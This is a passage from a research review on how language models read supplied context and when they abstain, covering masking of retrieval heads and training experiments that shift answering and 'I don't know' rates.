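The score alone doesn't show that a head matters, because a head could attend to "Lima" while other parts of the model produce the word. Wu and colleagues therefore masked heads to test their effect. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less harm. In a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, masking retrieval heads also lowered F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have answered from memory.

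The masked models tended to make things up. In one test, the needle was a statement that no activity in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park. A version of Llama 2 7B with its retrieval heads masked recommended going to the beach instead. Wu and colleagues describe three types of error, none of which is abstention: incomplete answers, invented answers and irrelevant material copied from the surrounding text.

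When the models invented answers, their retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input, where heads often attend when there is nothing useful to retrieve. The failed search was therefore detectable inside the model, but the model answered anyway. This would be evidence against the shared-mechanism account if the model normally abstained after a failed search. However, the Llama 2 version in the sandwich example was further trained only to handle longer text, so it may never have learned to abstain.

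### Heads that change from token to token

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that a model uses different heads as it writes different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads copied from the needle at a typical step, but 238 did so at least once. Lin and colleagues let the model produce each token, identified the heads that had copied it, then masked them and had the model produce the token again. This lowered accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20, even though the model partly compensated by using other heads.

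Lin and colleagues also conclude that even a long fixed list misses most of these changing heads, but their figures suggest otherwise. On the measure that Hanna and colleagues used for circuits, the overlap between the heads active at one step and the 100 heads with the highest average scores was only 0.1236. But it could hardly have been higher, because only about 13 heads are active at once. If x of those 13 are in the top 100, then

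x / (13 + 100 − x) = 0.1236

and x is about 12.4. A fixed list of 100 would therefore include nearly all the active heads. The same calculation puts about nine of the 13 in the top 20. These are rough estimates because the number of active heads varies from step to step.

Masking such a long list would cause other problems. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), masking more than 60 of the top retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B made benchmark scores collapse. The paper's final setup masked 40 heads, because masking too many caused incoherent repetition. Testing a model in that state could not show whether it was still able to abstain when it should.

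Retrieval heads form early in a model's development. Wu and colleagues found much the same heads in base models and the chat models derived from them, with correlations above 0.8 between their retrieval scores. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained 600-million-parameter models from scratch, first on ordinary-length text and then on long documents. Nearly all the retrieval heads present after the first stage remained after the second. In one design, the average number rose from four to seven, and all the original heads persisted.

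Tokui and colleagues compared only the ends of the two stages, so their results do not show when the heads first appeared. However, base models have retrieval heads, so these heads can form before any fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues found the same for the familiarity latents in Gemma. Fine-tuning could therefore make abstention depend on the outcome of reading, on familiarity or on both.

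### Separating reading from recall

Masking retrieval heads had little effect on the Mistral model's answers to general-knowledge questions when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, which suggests that it doesn't use the same heads to read context and recall facts. Masking did more harm when the model reasoned in writing, probably because the model then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

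*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation for contextual entrainment, the pull of text in the prompt on a model's answer. Masking 2–4% of attention heads roughly halved this pull in six models. When the prompt contained no context, masking lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average, with most of the loss in base models. When the prompt contained distracting text, masking improved accuracy in five of the six models.

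Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, used a different measure to find heads involved in reading. They gave Llama 3.2 3B twenty passages, only one of which contained the answer, and measured how much of each head's attention went to that passage while the model replied. They call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads. Unlike the retrieval score, this measure doesn't require a head to focus on the exact token the model is writing, so it can also detect heads that help locate the right passage without copying from it.

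Zhu and colleagues then changed how much attention the top 20 contextual heads, 3% of the total, gave to the relevant passage. They replaced each head's share of attention on that passage, π, with π^τ and rescaled the rest. With τ = 0.1, for example, a 10% share becomes 79%, while a τ above 1 reduces the share.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Twenty passages, no change | 59.0% |
| Twenty passages, more attention to the relevant one | 91.6% |
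| Twenty passages, less attention to the relevant one | 32.0% |
| The relevant passage alone | 84.7% |
| The 19 irrelevant passages alone | 27.6% |

The relevant passage raised accuracy from 27.6% to 59.0%, and reducing attention to it removed most of that benefit:

(59.0 − 32.0) / (59.0 − 27.6) ≈ 86%

This is a strong and selective way to impair reading in a small model. But Zhu and colleagues scored only whether each reply matched a reference answer, so the other 68% of replies could have been inventions, abstentions or a mixture. Their method also can't test abstention when no passage is supplied, because it depends on the model attending to a passage.

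Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared the heads that matter for recall with those that matter for understanding text. They used six models with 1.2 to 1.5 billion parameters, including some that are not standard transformers. Each prompt demonstrated a task with several examples. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, then inserted it into prompts whose examples had scrambled answers. They counted a head as more important the more its inserted output raised the score of the correct answer.

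In most of the models, the top heads for recalling facts, such as capitals and currencies, overlapped little with the top heads for contextual tasks. However, the contextual tasks asked for judgements, such as whether a text was hateful or positive, and didn't require the model to copy an answer from a passage. The important heads for these tasks were also less concentrated, so their ranking may be less reliable. As with Hanna and colleagues' circuits, the low overlap would be more informative if the researchers compared it with the overlap between two groups of contextual tasks.

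Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, gave models passages that contradict well-known facts, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They replaced the subject's name with meaningless tokens, then restored groups of activations to see which brought back the original answer. In Llama 2 7B and GPT2-XL, following a passage depended on activity spread across the model, whereas earlier research had traced factual recall to more specific places. These patterns could be used to tell with 92.8% accuracy whether the model had followed the passage. Like Brink and colleagues' attribution probe, this result suggests that a model's internal activity depends on where its answer comes from.

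The evidence supports at least partly separate mechanisms for reading context and recalling learned facts, but none of these experiments tested whether both feed into a common stage that determines whether the model answers or abstains.

### Adding memories to different parts of a model

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) tested the separation by training new memories into chosen parts of Qwen2.5-3B. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The model learned five-digit codes for 1,600 entities with names such as E000836. In different versions, the researchers applied LoRA to the weights that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, the weights that determine what information the heads pass on, the MLP layers, or all three.

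The researchers first trained each of the four versions with a single question format. All four then recalled every code when asked in that format, but none could do so when the question was reworded. After training with 53 formats, at least the versions that could store the codes became better at answering reworded questions. The researchers also tested whether each version could still read a code from the prompt when it belonged to an entity that wasn't in the training data.

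| Weights altered | Reading after one format | Reading after 53 formats | Recall after 53 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where heads look | 99.5% | 95% | 12% |
| What heads carry | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| MLP layers | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The MLP layers stored memories best, but storing them there could destroy the model's ability to read from context, so that ability doesn't depend on attention heads alone. The training may also have taught the model to answer from memory regardless of what the prompt contained, since none of the training examples required it to read a code from the prompt.

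Before training, the model declined questions about unknown entities, but after any of the four alterations it invented codes for them. Training that changed only the heads' attention patterns, using one question format, left the reading score at 99.5% but apparently eliminated abstention. This is a dissociation between reading and abstention within one model, although Liang and colleagues do not draw the comparison. They give examples of invented codes but no abstention rate, and they count any reply that contains the right code as a correct reading.

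A shared mechanism could still produce this result. Every training example in the single-format version had a five-digit code as its answer, so the model may have learned to reply to such questions with five digits, which would amount to a lower threshold for answering.

Liang and colleagues' activation measurements support this possibility. The researchers calculated how far the model's internal state was from the nearest state associated with a trained entity. This distance averaged 22 for trained entities and 133 for untrained ones, and it separated the two groups perfectly. The altered model's activations thus contained the information needed to abstain, but the model gave codes anyway. The versions that lost the ability to read context also invented codes, so there was no sign that a model could lose that ability and still abstain.

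Liang and colleagues argue that this information appears too late to influence whether a model uses its memory or the prompt. In their tests, it became reliable around layer 24 of 36, after attention heads had done most of their routing. But the distance measure already had an AUROC of 0.93 at layer 12, and familiarity latents in Gemma's middle layers can change how heads fetch attributes, so the information might still influence that choice in earlier layers.

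### When a passage contradicts memory

Much of the research on how models read context concerns which answer a model gives when a passage contradicts its memory. Jin and colleagues (2024) identified memory heads, which are attention heads that mainly support recall, and context heads, which mainly bring in information from the prompt. The division is a matter of degree, since a head can contribute to both.

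Studies differ widely on how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they remember. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, but Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed a single contradicting passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the quality of the passages explains this difference, and that other apparent contradictions come from comparing three different situations.

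When a model sees only a contradicting document, the document's quality matters most. The strength of the model's memory matters most if it has already committed to its own answer, and the task matters most if the instructions specify which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested this account on five models, all much larger than the small models considered here.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 99.1% of contradicting statements when they were shown alone, but 85.1% when it had already given its own answer. After giving an answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the contradicting statement for 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of well-known ones. When told to use their own knowledge, models followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, down from nearly 100%.

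Once a model has answered, its earlier answer is part of the prompt, so the model may be choosing between two pieces of supplied text rather than relying on memory alone. The effect of a fact's popularity suggests that memory still matters, but these behavioural tests cannot identify the internal parts responsible.

Choosing between two answers is also different from abstaining when there is no answer, and a component can affect one without affecting the other. Suppose a passage wrongly says that Marie Curie was born in Lima, and the model gives "Lima" a score of 5, "Warsaw" 4 and "I don't know" 2. Lowering the score for "Lima" by 3 changes the answer to "Warsaw". Lowering the scores for both cities by 4 makes the model abstain, although it still scores "Lima" above "Warsaw". A question about Maren Oskeld asked without a passage involves no conflict, because neither the context nor the model's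 memory contains an answer.

Liang and colleagues' distance measure separated trained from untrained entities perfectly, but when a prompt contradicted a stored code, it was much worse at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC below 0.75. The entity was familiar in those cases, so detecting unfamiliarity could not reveal the problem.

### Doubt about a correct answer

Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested whether the attention heads that read an answer also keep a model confident in it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B texts of up to 5,000 tokens, each with a needle (an inserted fact), and asked a question about it. After the model answered correctly, they asked whether it was sure and told it to reply only "yes" or "no". With no heads masked, it said "no" in 85 of 400 trials, withdrawing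 a correct answer.

The researchers then masked either the heads with the highest retrieval scores or the same number of random heads while the model answered the second question. With up to 30 heads masked, the share of "yes" replies declined gradually and by similar amounts in both conditions. If the model had checked its answer by rereading the needle, masking retrieval heads should have reduced its certainty more than masking random heads did. Singha Roy and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads are not the main source of the model's certainty.

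The random masks did more general damage, which weakens the comparison. Masking 10 to 50 random heads produced 6 to 15 incoherent replies at each level, while masking retrieval heads produced none. Incoherence could explain part of the decline with random heads but not with retrieval heads, so the comparison may hide a small effect on certainty that is specific to retrieval heads.

Next, Singha Roy and colleagues looked for other heads that might cause the doubt. They recorded which heads attended most strongly to the word "yes" or "no" when the model wrongly withdrew an answer. They then masked the highest-scoring heads and tested the model on needles they had not used to select those heads.

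| Heads masked | "Yes" replies about correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| One selected head | 69.0% |
| Two selected heads | 72.3% |
| Top 5 | 82.5% |
| Top 10 | 78.0% |
| Top 15 | 72.8% |
| Top 20 | 54.0% |

Masking five heads raised the share of "yes" replies by 15 points. General damage probably doesn't explain the increase, since masking random heads lowered the share. But the 400 trials used only five needles, so the share could move by 20 points if every reply for one needle changed. The researchers also compared several masks on the same trials, so the best result probably overstates the benefit.

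Singha Roy and colleagues call these non-retrieval heads, but they may still copy from the prompt. The second question contained the words "yes" and "no", and the researchers selected heads because they attended to those words. A head that copied "no" from the instructions would have a low retrieval score because that score counts only copying from the needle. These heads might therefore carry a decision into the reply rather than determine whether the answer is right.

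Masking the heads could also make the model say "yes" more often in general. To check this, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the conversation and asked the model whether it was sure. It said "no" every time, with or without the mask, but masking could have weakened its preference for "no" without changing its replies. On five other sets of questions, masking slightly increased "yes" replies about wrong answers. It also increased "yes" replies about correct answers on easier questions, but reduced them on mathematics questions. A lower threshold for saying "yes" could explain part of the effect, but not the decrease on mathematics.

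With the heads masked, the model's initial accuracy on those other questions stayed about the same. The doubt a model expresses can therefore change without much effect on its ability to answer. Together with the small effect of retrieval heads on doubt, this suggests that the model uses separate parts to find an answer and to endorse it afterwards. However, the researchers masked retrieval heads only after the model had answered, so they did not measure how much the same mask impaired reading, and the results do not show a double dissociation between context use and abstention.

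Doubting a correct answer is also different from admitting ignorance. The model already had an answer in its context, and the second question may have led it to defer to a sceptical user. The experiment included no questions about unfamiliar people without a passage, and the model could not reply "I don't know".

### Disabling reading and measuring abstention

No published experiment appears to disable the attention heads a model uses to read context and then measure how often the model declines to answer questions about unfamiliar entities. This lesion test would distinguish the three accounts.

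*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) comes closest, but it blocks access to supplied text instead of disabling heads. Its prompts repeat a note giving the label on an envelope and tell the model to answer "UNKNOWN" if it cannot determine the label. The experiment masks one occurrence of the note in the model's stored representation of the prompt. Whether the model then abstains depends on which occurrence is masked, how the question is worded and whether the prompt mentions "UNKNOWN".

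When the question was more explicit, the mask reduced the correct label's advantage over "UNKNOWN" from 11.3 to 8.5 on a logarithmic scale, but the model still gave the label. Blocking a source can therefore move a model closer to abstaining without changing its reply. This is consistent with all three accounts, because poorer reading would lower the label's score even if nothing raised the score for "UNKNOWN".

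The missing experiment seems feasible in Llama 3.1 8B by masking about 40 retrieval heads. Researchers would need a fixed list of heads, because Lin and colleagues' more powerful method identifies heads by what they copy from a passage and would find none without a passage.

The controls could follow *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which selected retrieval heads on one set of inputs, tested them on another, and compared the results with those from masking the same number of other heads in the same layers. Matching the layers matters because heads in the middle of a model may do more general work than heads near the beginning or end. Researchers would also have to confirm that the masked model could still recall facts about well-known people. Otherwise, an increase in abstention on questions about Curie might only mean that the model could no longer recall where she was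 born.

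## Training experiments and their effects on both capacities

Researchers can train a model to improve one capacity and see whether the other changes, rather than damaging one and checking the other. If teaching small models to read passages had a reliable effect on how often they admit ignorance, the two capacities would have to share something, though it might be only the habit of answering. A model trained on thousands of questions that all have answers may learn to answer everything, including a question about Maren Oskeld that comes with no passage.

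As in the earlier threshold example, the AUROC of the familiarity signal helps distinguish a changed habit from a changed signal. Lowering the threshold reduces abstention but leaves the AUROC unchanged, whereas damage to the signal would lower it. Training can also cause a general loss of skill, where the model gives wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Raising the threshold can't cause that, because it only turns answers into abstentions.

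### Knowledge without admissions of ignorance

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), Chen, Lian and colleagues trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese texts, without instruction tuning. They compared its perplexity on real historical events with its perplexity on invented ones, such as an emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. Across seven training checkpoints, the ratio of invented-event to real-event perplexity grew from 1.21 to 1.50, but the share of replies to unfamiliar questions that contained an expression of uncertainty stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

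The growth from 1.21 to 1.50 is weak evidence because it comes from three prompts per group. On those prompts, the difference between real and invented events was not significant (p = 0.27), and one of the three pairs showed the opposite of the expected difference. A larger test with 92 prompts per group gave a clear ratio of 2.39, but Chen and colleagues did not use that set to track the model during training. Four sizes of GPT-2, an older English model, provide better evidence that the signal grows. The ratio rose from 1.70 at 124 million parameters to 2.51 at 1.56 billion, while the rate of expressed uncertainty on unfamiliar questions stayed at about 4–5%.

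Counting uncertain phrases is a poor way to measure admitted ignorance. The Chinese model used them more often on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), probably because speakers in classical texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training to admit ignorance. Their results fit the finding that Gemma's familiarity latents exist before it is trained as an assistant. The results separate knowing from admitting ignorance, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether using context is also separate from admitting ignorance.

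### Later stages of training

Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each stage of training in Tülu 3, a series of open models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model first learned to imitate example replies, then learned from preferences between replies. Both stages tended to improve accuracy and abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention fell sharply during the imitation stage on questions whose context lacked a needed detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such questions may be rare in the training data.

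Training can apparently teach a model to abstain on some kinds of question while making it more willing to answer when its context is insufficient. This is hard to explain with one abstention threshold for every question, since moving it would raise or lower abstention on all of them.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that software could check, and abstention got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same effect in two larger models trained to reason, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. These abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, including on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information. When the 32-billion-parameter model was allowed to reason at greater length, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or declined, and it often invented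 the missing information.

Reasoning training made these models better at using the information in complete problems but worse at admitting that a problem was incomplete. This could happen even if the two capacities share mechanisms. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded definite, confident answers, which would lower the models' threshold for answering.

Newer work suggests that the harm is avoidable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning improves abstention. However, the prompt used in both training and testing included a warning that the task might lack necessary information, so the improvement may depend partly on it.

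Thakur and colleagues found that reasoning can also affect the two kinds of ignorance differently. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3 4B lowered abstention from 27% to 13% without passages, but raised it from 51% to 63% with passages that lacked the answer. With passages, the model's accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 60% to 64%. Reasoning seems to have helped this model both read the passages and notice when they lacked the answer.

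The drop without passages may partly reflect how Thakur and colleagues score denials. The benefit with passages also varied by model. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, reasoning lowered abstention from 36% to 16%.

### Training a model only to read

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They fine-tuned several versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions. One version received helpful passages and the correct answer with every training question, so it practised only reading. A second received no passages and learned to say "I don't know" to questions the model had previously got wrong. A third learned the same reply, but with unhelpful passages in the prompt. The second and third versions also practised giving the correct answer to questions the model already knew.

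The table shows how often each version abstained on questions the original model could answer from memory and on those it couldn't. The last column gives the researchers' measure of how well each version uses a helpful passage presented with nine unhelpful ones.

| Training | Abstention with no passage (known / unknown) | Abstention with ten unhelpful passages (known / unknown) | Use of one helpful passage in ten |
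|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% | 74% |
| Reading helpful passages | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 72% |
| Abstaining without passages | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% | 68% |
| Abstaining with unhelpful passages | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% | 59% |

The rates for unknown questions follow from other figures that Zhou and colleagues report. For the version that learned to abstain without passages, 19.0% of all replies to questions without passages were abstentions, and 71.9% of those were appropriate. The published rates imply that about 49.3% of the questions were unknown, so the model abstained on

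0.190 × 0.719 / 0.493 ≈ 28%

of them.

After training on helpful passages, the model never abstained, even on unknown questions with unhelpful passages, where it had previously abstained 37% of the time. Its use of one helpful passage among ten hardly changed. When all ten passages were helpful, its use of context rose from 76% to 82%, but better reading would not explain why it stopped abstaining when none were helpful. A simpler explanation is that every training example had an answer, and the model learned to always give one.

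Zhou and colleagues then measured the model's uncertainty and made it abstain above a threshold. With unhelpful passages, the share of questions it either answered correctly or abstained from when it didn't know the answer rose from 40% to 68%. The training had therefore removed the habit of abstaining but not every sign that the model didn't know an answer. Storing new codes in Qwen2.5-3B had a similar effect, even in the version that could still read codes from the prompt.

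### Answering and abstaining in one pass

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tried to improve a model's answers and its abstention without changing its weights. They trained a small network to add vectors to the residual stream at three middle layers, which helps the model answer. To decide whether to abstain, they used a difference-of-averages direction d, like the one Lavi and colleagues used, pointing towards sufficient contexts. If h is the activation vector just before the answer, the score is

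s = d · h

and the system abstains when s is low. The aim was to do both in a single run of the model.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edits raised accuracy from 51% to 73% on a test of choosing the more likely of two explanations. But they also made the sufficiency score less reliable, lowering its AUROC from 0.962 to 0.913 on that test and from 0.919 to 0.836 on HellaSwag, a reasoning dataset not used to train the edits or calculate the direction. In the seven-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell by only 0.016 on HellaSwag and rose slightly on the original test.

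To repair the damage, Luo and colleagues trained a second network, M, to reconstruct the original activations from the edited ones. Training minimised

‖M(h edited) − h original‖²

and used no labels for whether the context was sufficient. They then calculated the score from M's output. On HellaSwag, the small model's AUROC recovered from 0.836 to 0.888, or 63% of the loss. M receives only the edited activations, so it can't recover information about a prompt that they no longer contain. Much of the information about sufficiency had therefore survived, but in a form that the original direction read badly.

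This is only weak evidence that answering and judging sufficiency share a representation, because two of the three edits in this model come before the layer where the score is read, and a large edit may disturb many unrelated directions. Measuring the damage to a direction for something else, such as the topic of the text, would be a useful control. Luo and colleagues also note that replacing text to make these contexts insufficient left traces detectable with the direction early in the model. On SQuAD 2.0, where people had labelled the questions as answerable or not, the AUROC was lower but followed a similar pattern, falling from 0.836 to 0.782 with the edits and recovering to 0.811.

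In a second experiment, which bears more directly on reading, Luo and colleagues trained edits only on answerable questions. Accuracy on these questions rose in all 36 combinations of four datasets, three model sizes and three editing methods, by between 0.7 and 44 points, but the edited models tended to stop abstaining on their own. Using the repaired sufficiency score to decide when to abstain raised the share of questions handled correctly by 23 to 48 points over the edited models alone.

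This matches the result when Zhou and colleagues trained a model only to read. In both cases, training on answering from text removed abstention but left information that could support it. Training may have altered a shared last step, where the model chooses whether to answer, as the partly shared account suggests. But a general habit of answering would have the same effect even if reading and detecting ignorance were otherwise separate. Luo and colleagues also tested only whether the text was sufficient, not whether the model recognised an unfamiliar entity.

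### Training a model only to abstain

Zhou and colleagues trained a model to abstain from answering, using prompts without passages. The training also made the model more cautious when prompts included unhelpful passages, but most of its ability to distinguish unknown questions from known ones did not carry over. Without a passage, it abstained on 28% of unknown questions and 11% of known ones. With unhelpful passages, it abstained on 76% of unknown questions and 68% of known ones.

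After training, the model's use of one helpful passage among ten fell from 74% to 68%. The published percentages suggest that there were only about 150 unknown questions, so the six-point drop could easily be chance. The harm was clearer without passages, where the share of known questions the model answered wrongly rose from 22% to 34%. A higher threshold for answering would have lowered that share or left it unchanged, so the training must have damaged recall or some more general skill.

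The version trained to abstain with unhelpful passages was more selective. It also abstained more often on prompts without passages, with the rate rising from 5% to 17% on unknown questions and from 0% to 4% on known ones. The training could have taught the model to use familiarity in both situations, because every training prompt contained only unhelpful passages and the model had to base its decision to abstain on what it knew. The transfer therefore does not necessarily show that a signal for whether a passage is sufficient also helps the model admit ignorance without one.

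This version also scored lower than the original model when only one of ten passages was helpful (59% versus 74%). It abstained on 23% of all questions in that condition, while the original never abstained. When all ten passages were helpful, it scored 75%, almost the same as the original's 76%. It could still use passages, but may have learned to disregard them when most were unhelpful.

Zhou and colleagues say that all their fine-tuned models used context less well than the original. Their figures support this when nine of the ten passages were unhelpful, but when all ten were helpful, three of the fine-tuned models did better than the original. One of those three was trained on the examples that taught abstention together with others that always gave an answer. With unhelpful passages, it abstained on only 10% of unknown questions, compared with 58% for the model trained on the abstention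 examples alone. The mix of training examples can therefore largely determine whether the model abstains.

Other experiments suggest that trained abstention can depend on superficial features of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model may have learned to treat the missing instruction as a cue to answer.

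Luo and colleagues found a similar problem when they used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a passage was sufficient to answer a question. The model reached 91% accuracy on the dataset it was trained on but only 69% on others. When they instead classified passages using a fixed direction in the same model's activations, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. So if a model trained to abstain when a passage is insufficient doesn't also abstain on unfamiliar entities, the two kinds of ignorance may still share a signal that the training didn't teach the model to use.

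The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline questions they couldn't answer and to refuse harmful requests. Training them to refuse harmful requests first substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the opposite order preserved both. A loss of accuracy after abstention training may therefore result from the training procedure rather than from a conflict between answering and abstaining.

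### Training both capacities together

Kim and colleagues tested whether small models can learn to use supplied passages and to abstain without losing either ability. They trained each model on 1,000 questions, half of which it could already answer, and paired each question with four passages: the original, a copy with a false answer substituted, a random passage, and a search result that lacked the answer. They trained one version of each model to always answer and another to abstain when it didn't know the answer and the passage didn't supply it.

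The results for Llama 3 8B differed across the four combinations of knowledge and passage.

| What the model has | Trained always to answer | Trained to abstain when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, and a passage that contradicts it | Usually follows the passage | About as accurate |
| No knowledge, but a passage with the answer | Usually reads the answer | About as accurate, and rarely abstains |
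| Knowledge, but an uninformative passage | Answers from memory more often | Abstains on more questions it could answer |
| No knowledge and an uninformative passage | Gives wrong answers | Abstains more appropriately than with prompting alone |

Learning to abstain did not noticeably reduce the model's ability to give answers that the passage supported. It mainly hurt the model's ability to answer from memory when the passage was unhelpful, especially on datasets it hadn't been trained on. In those cases, the drop in accuracy matched the rise in mistaken abstention, as would happen if the threshold for answering from memory were too high.

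The model trained to abstain did so more selectively than chance. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, the version trained always to answer was right 75.5% of the time and wrong 24.5%. The version trained to abstain was right 67.9% of the time, wrong 15.3%, and abstained 16.8%. Its net loss of correct answers was therefore 7.6 points, or 45% of its abstentions, whereas random abstention would have made that share about 75%. On biomedical questions, which it was not trained on, the same calculation gives 35%, compared with 63% for random abstention.

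The benefit varied across models. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers 17.4% of the time when prompted to abstain if necessary, but 22.5% after training. Prompting made it abstain more often but also made it give fewer correct answers.

Kim and colleagues trained both capacities directly, so their results don't show whether improving one would have improved the other. They do show that learning to abstain need not impair context use. The weaker context use in one of Zhou and colleagues' abstention-trained versions may therefore have come from training only on unhelpful passages, since Kim and colleagues' version was also trained on helpful ones.
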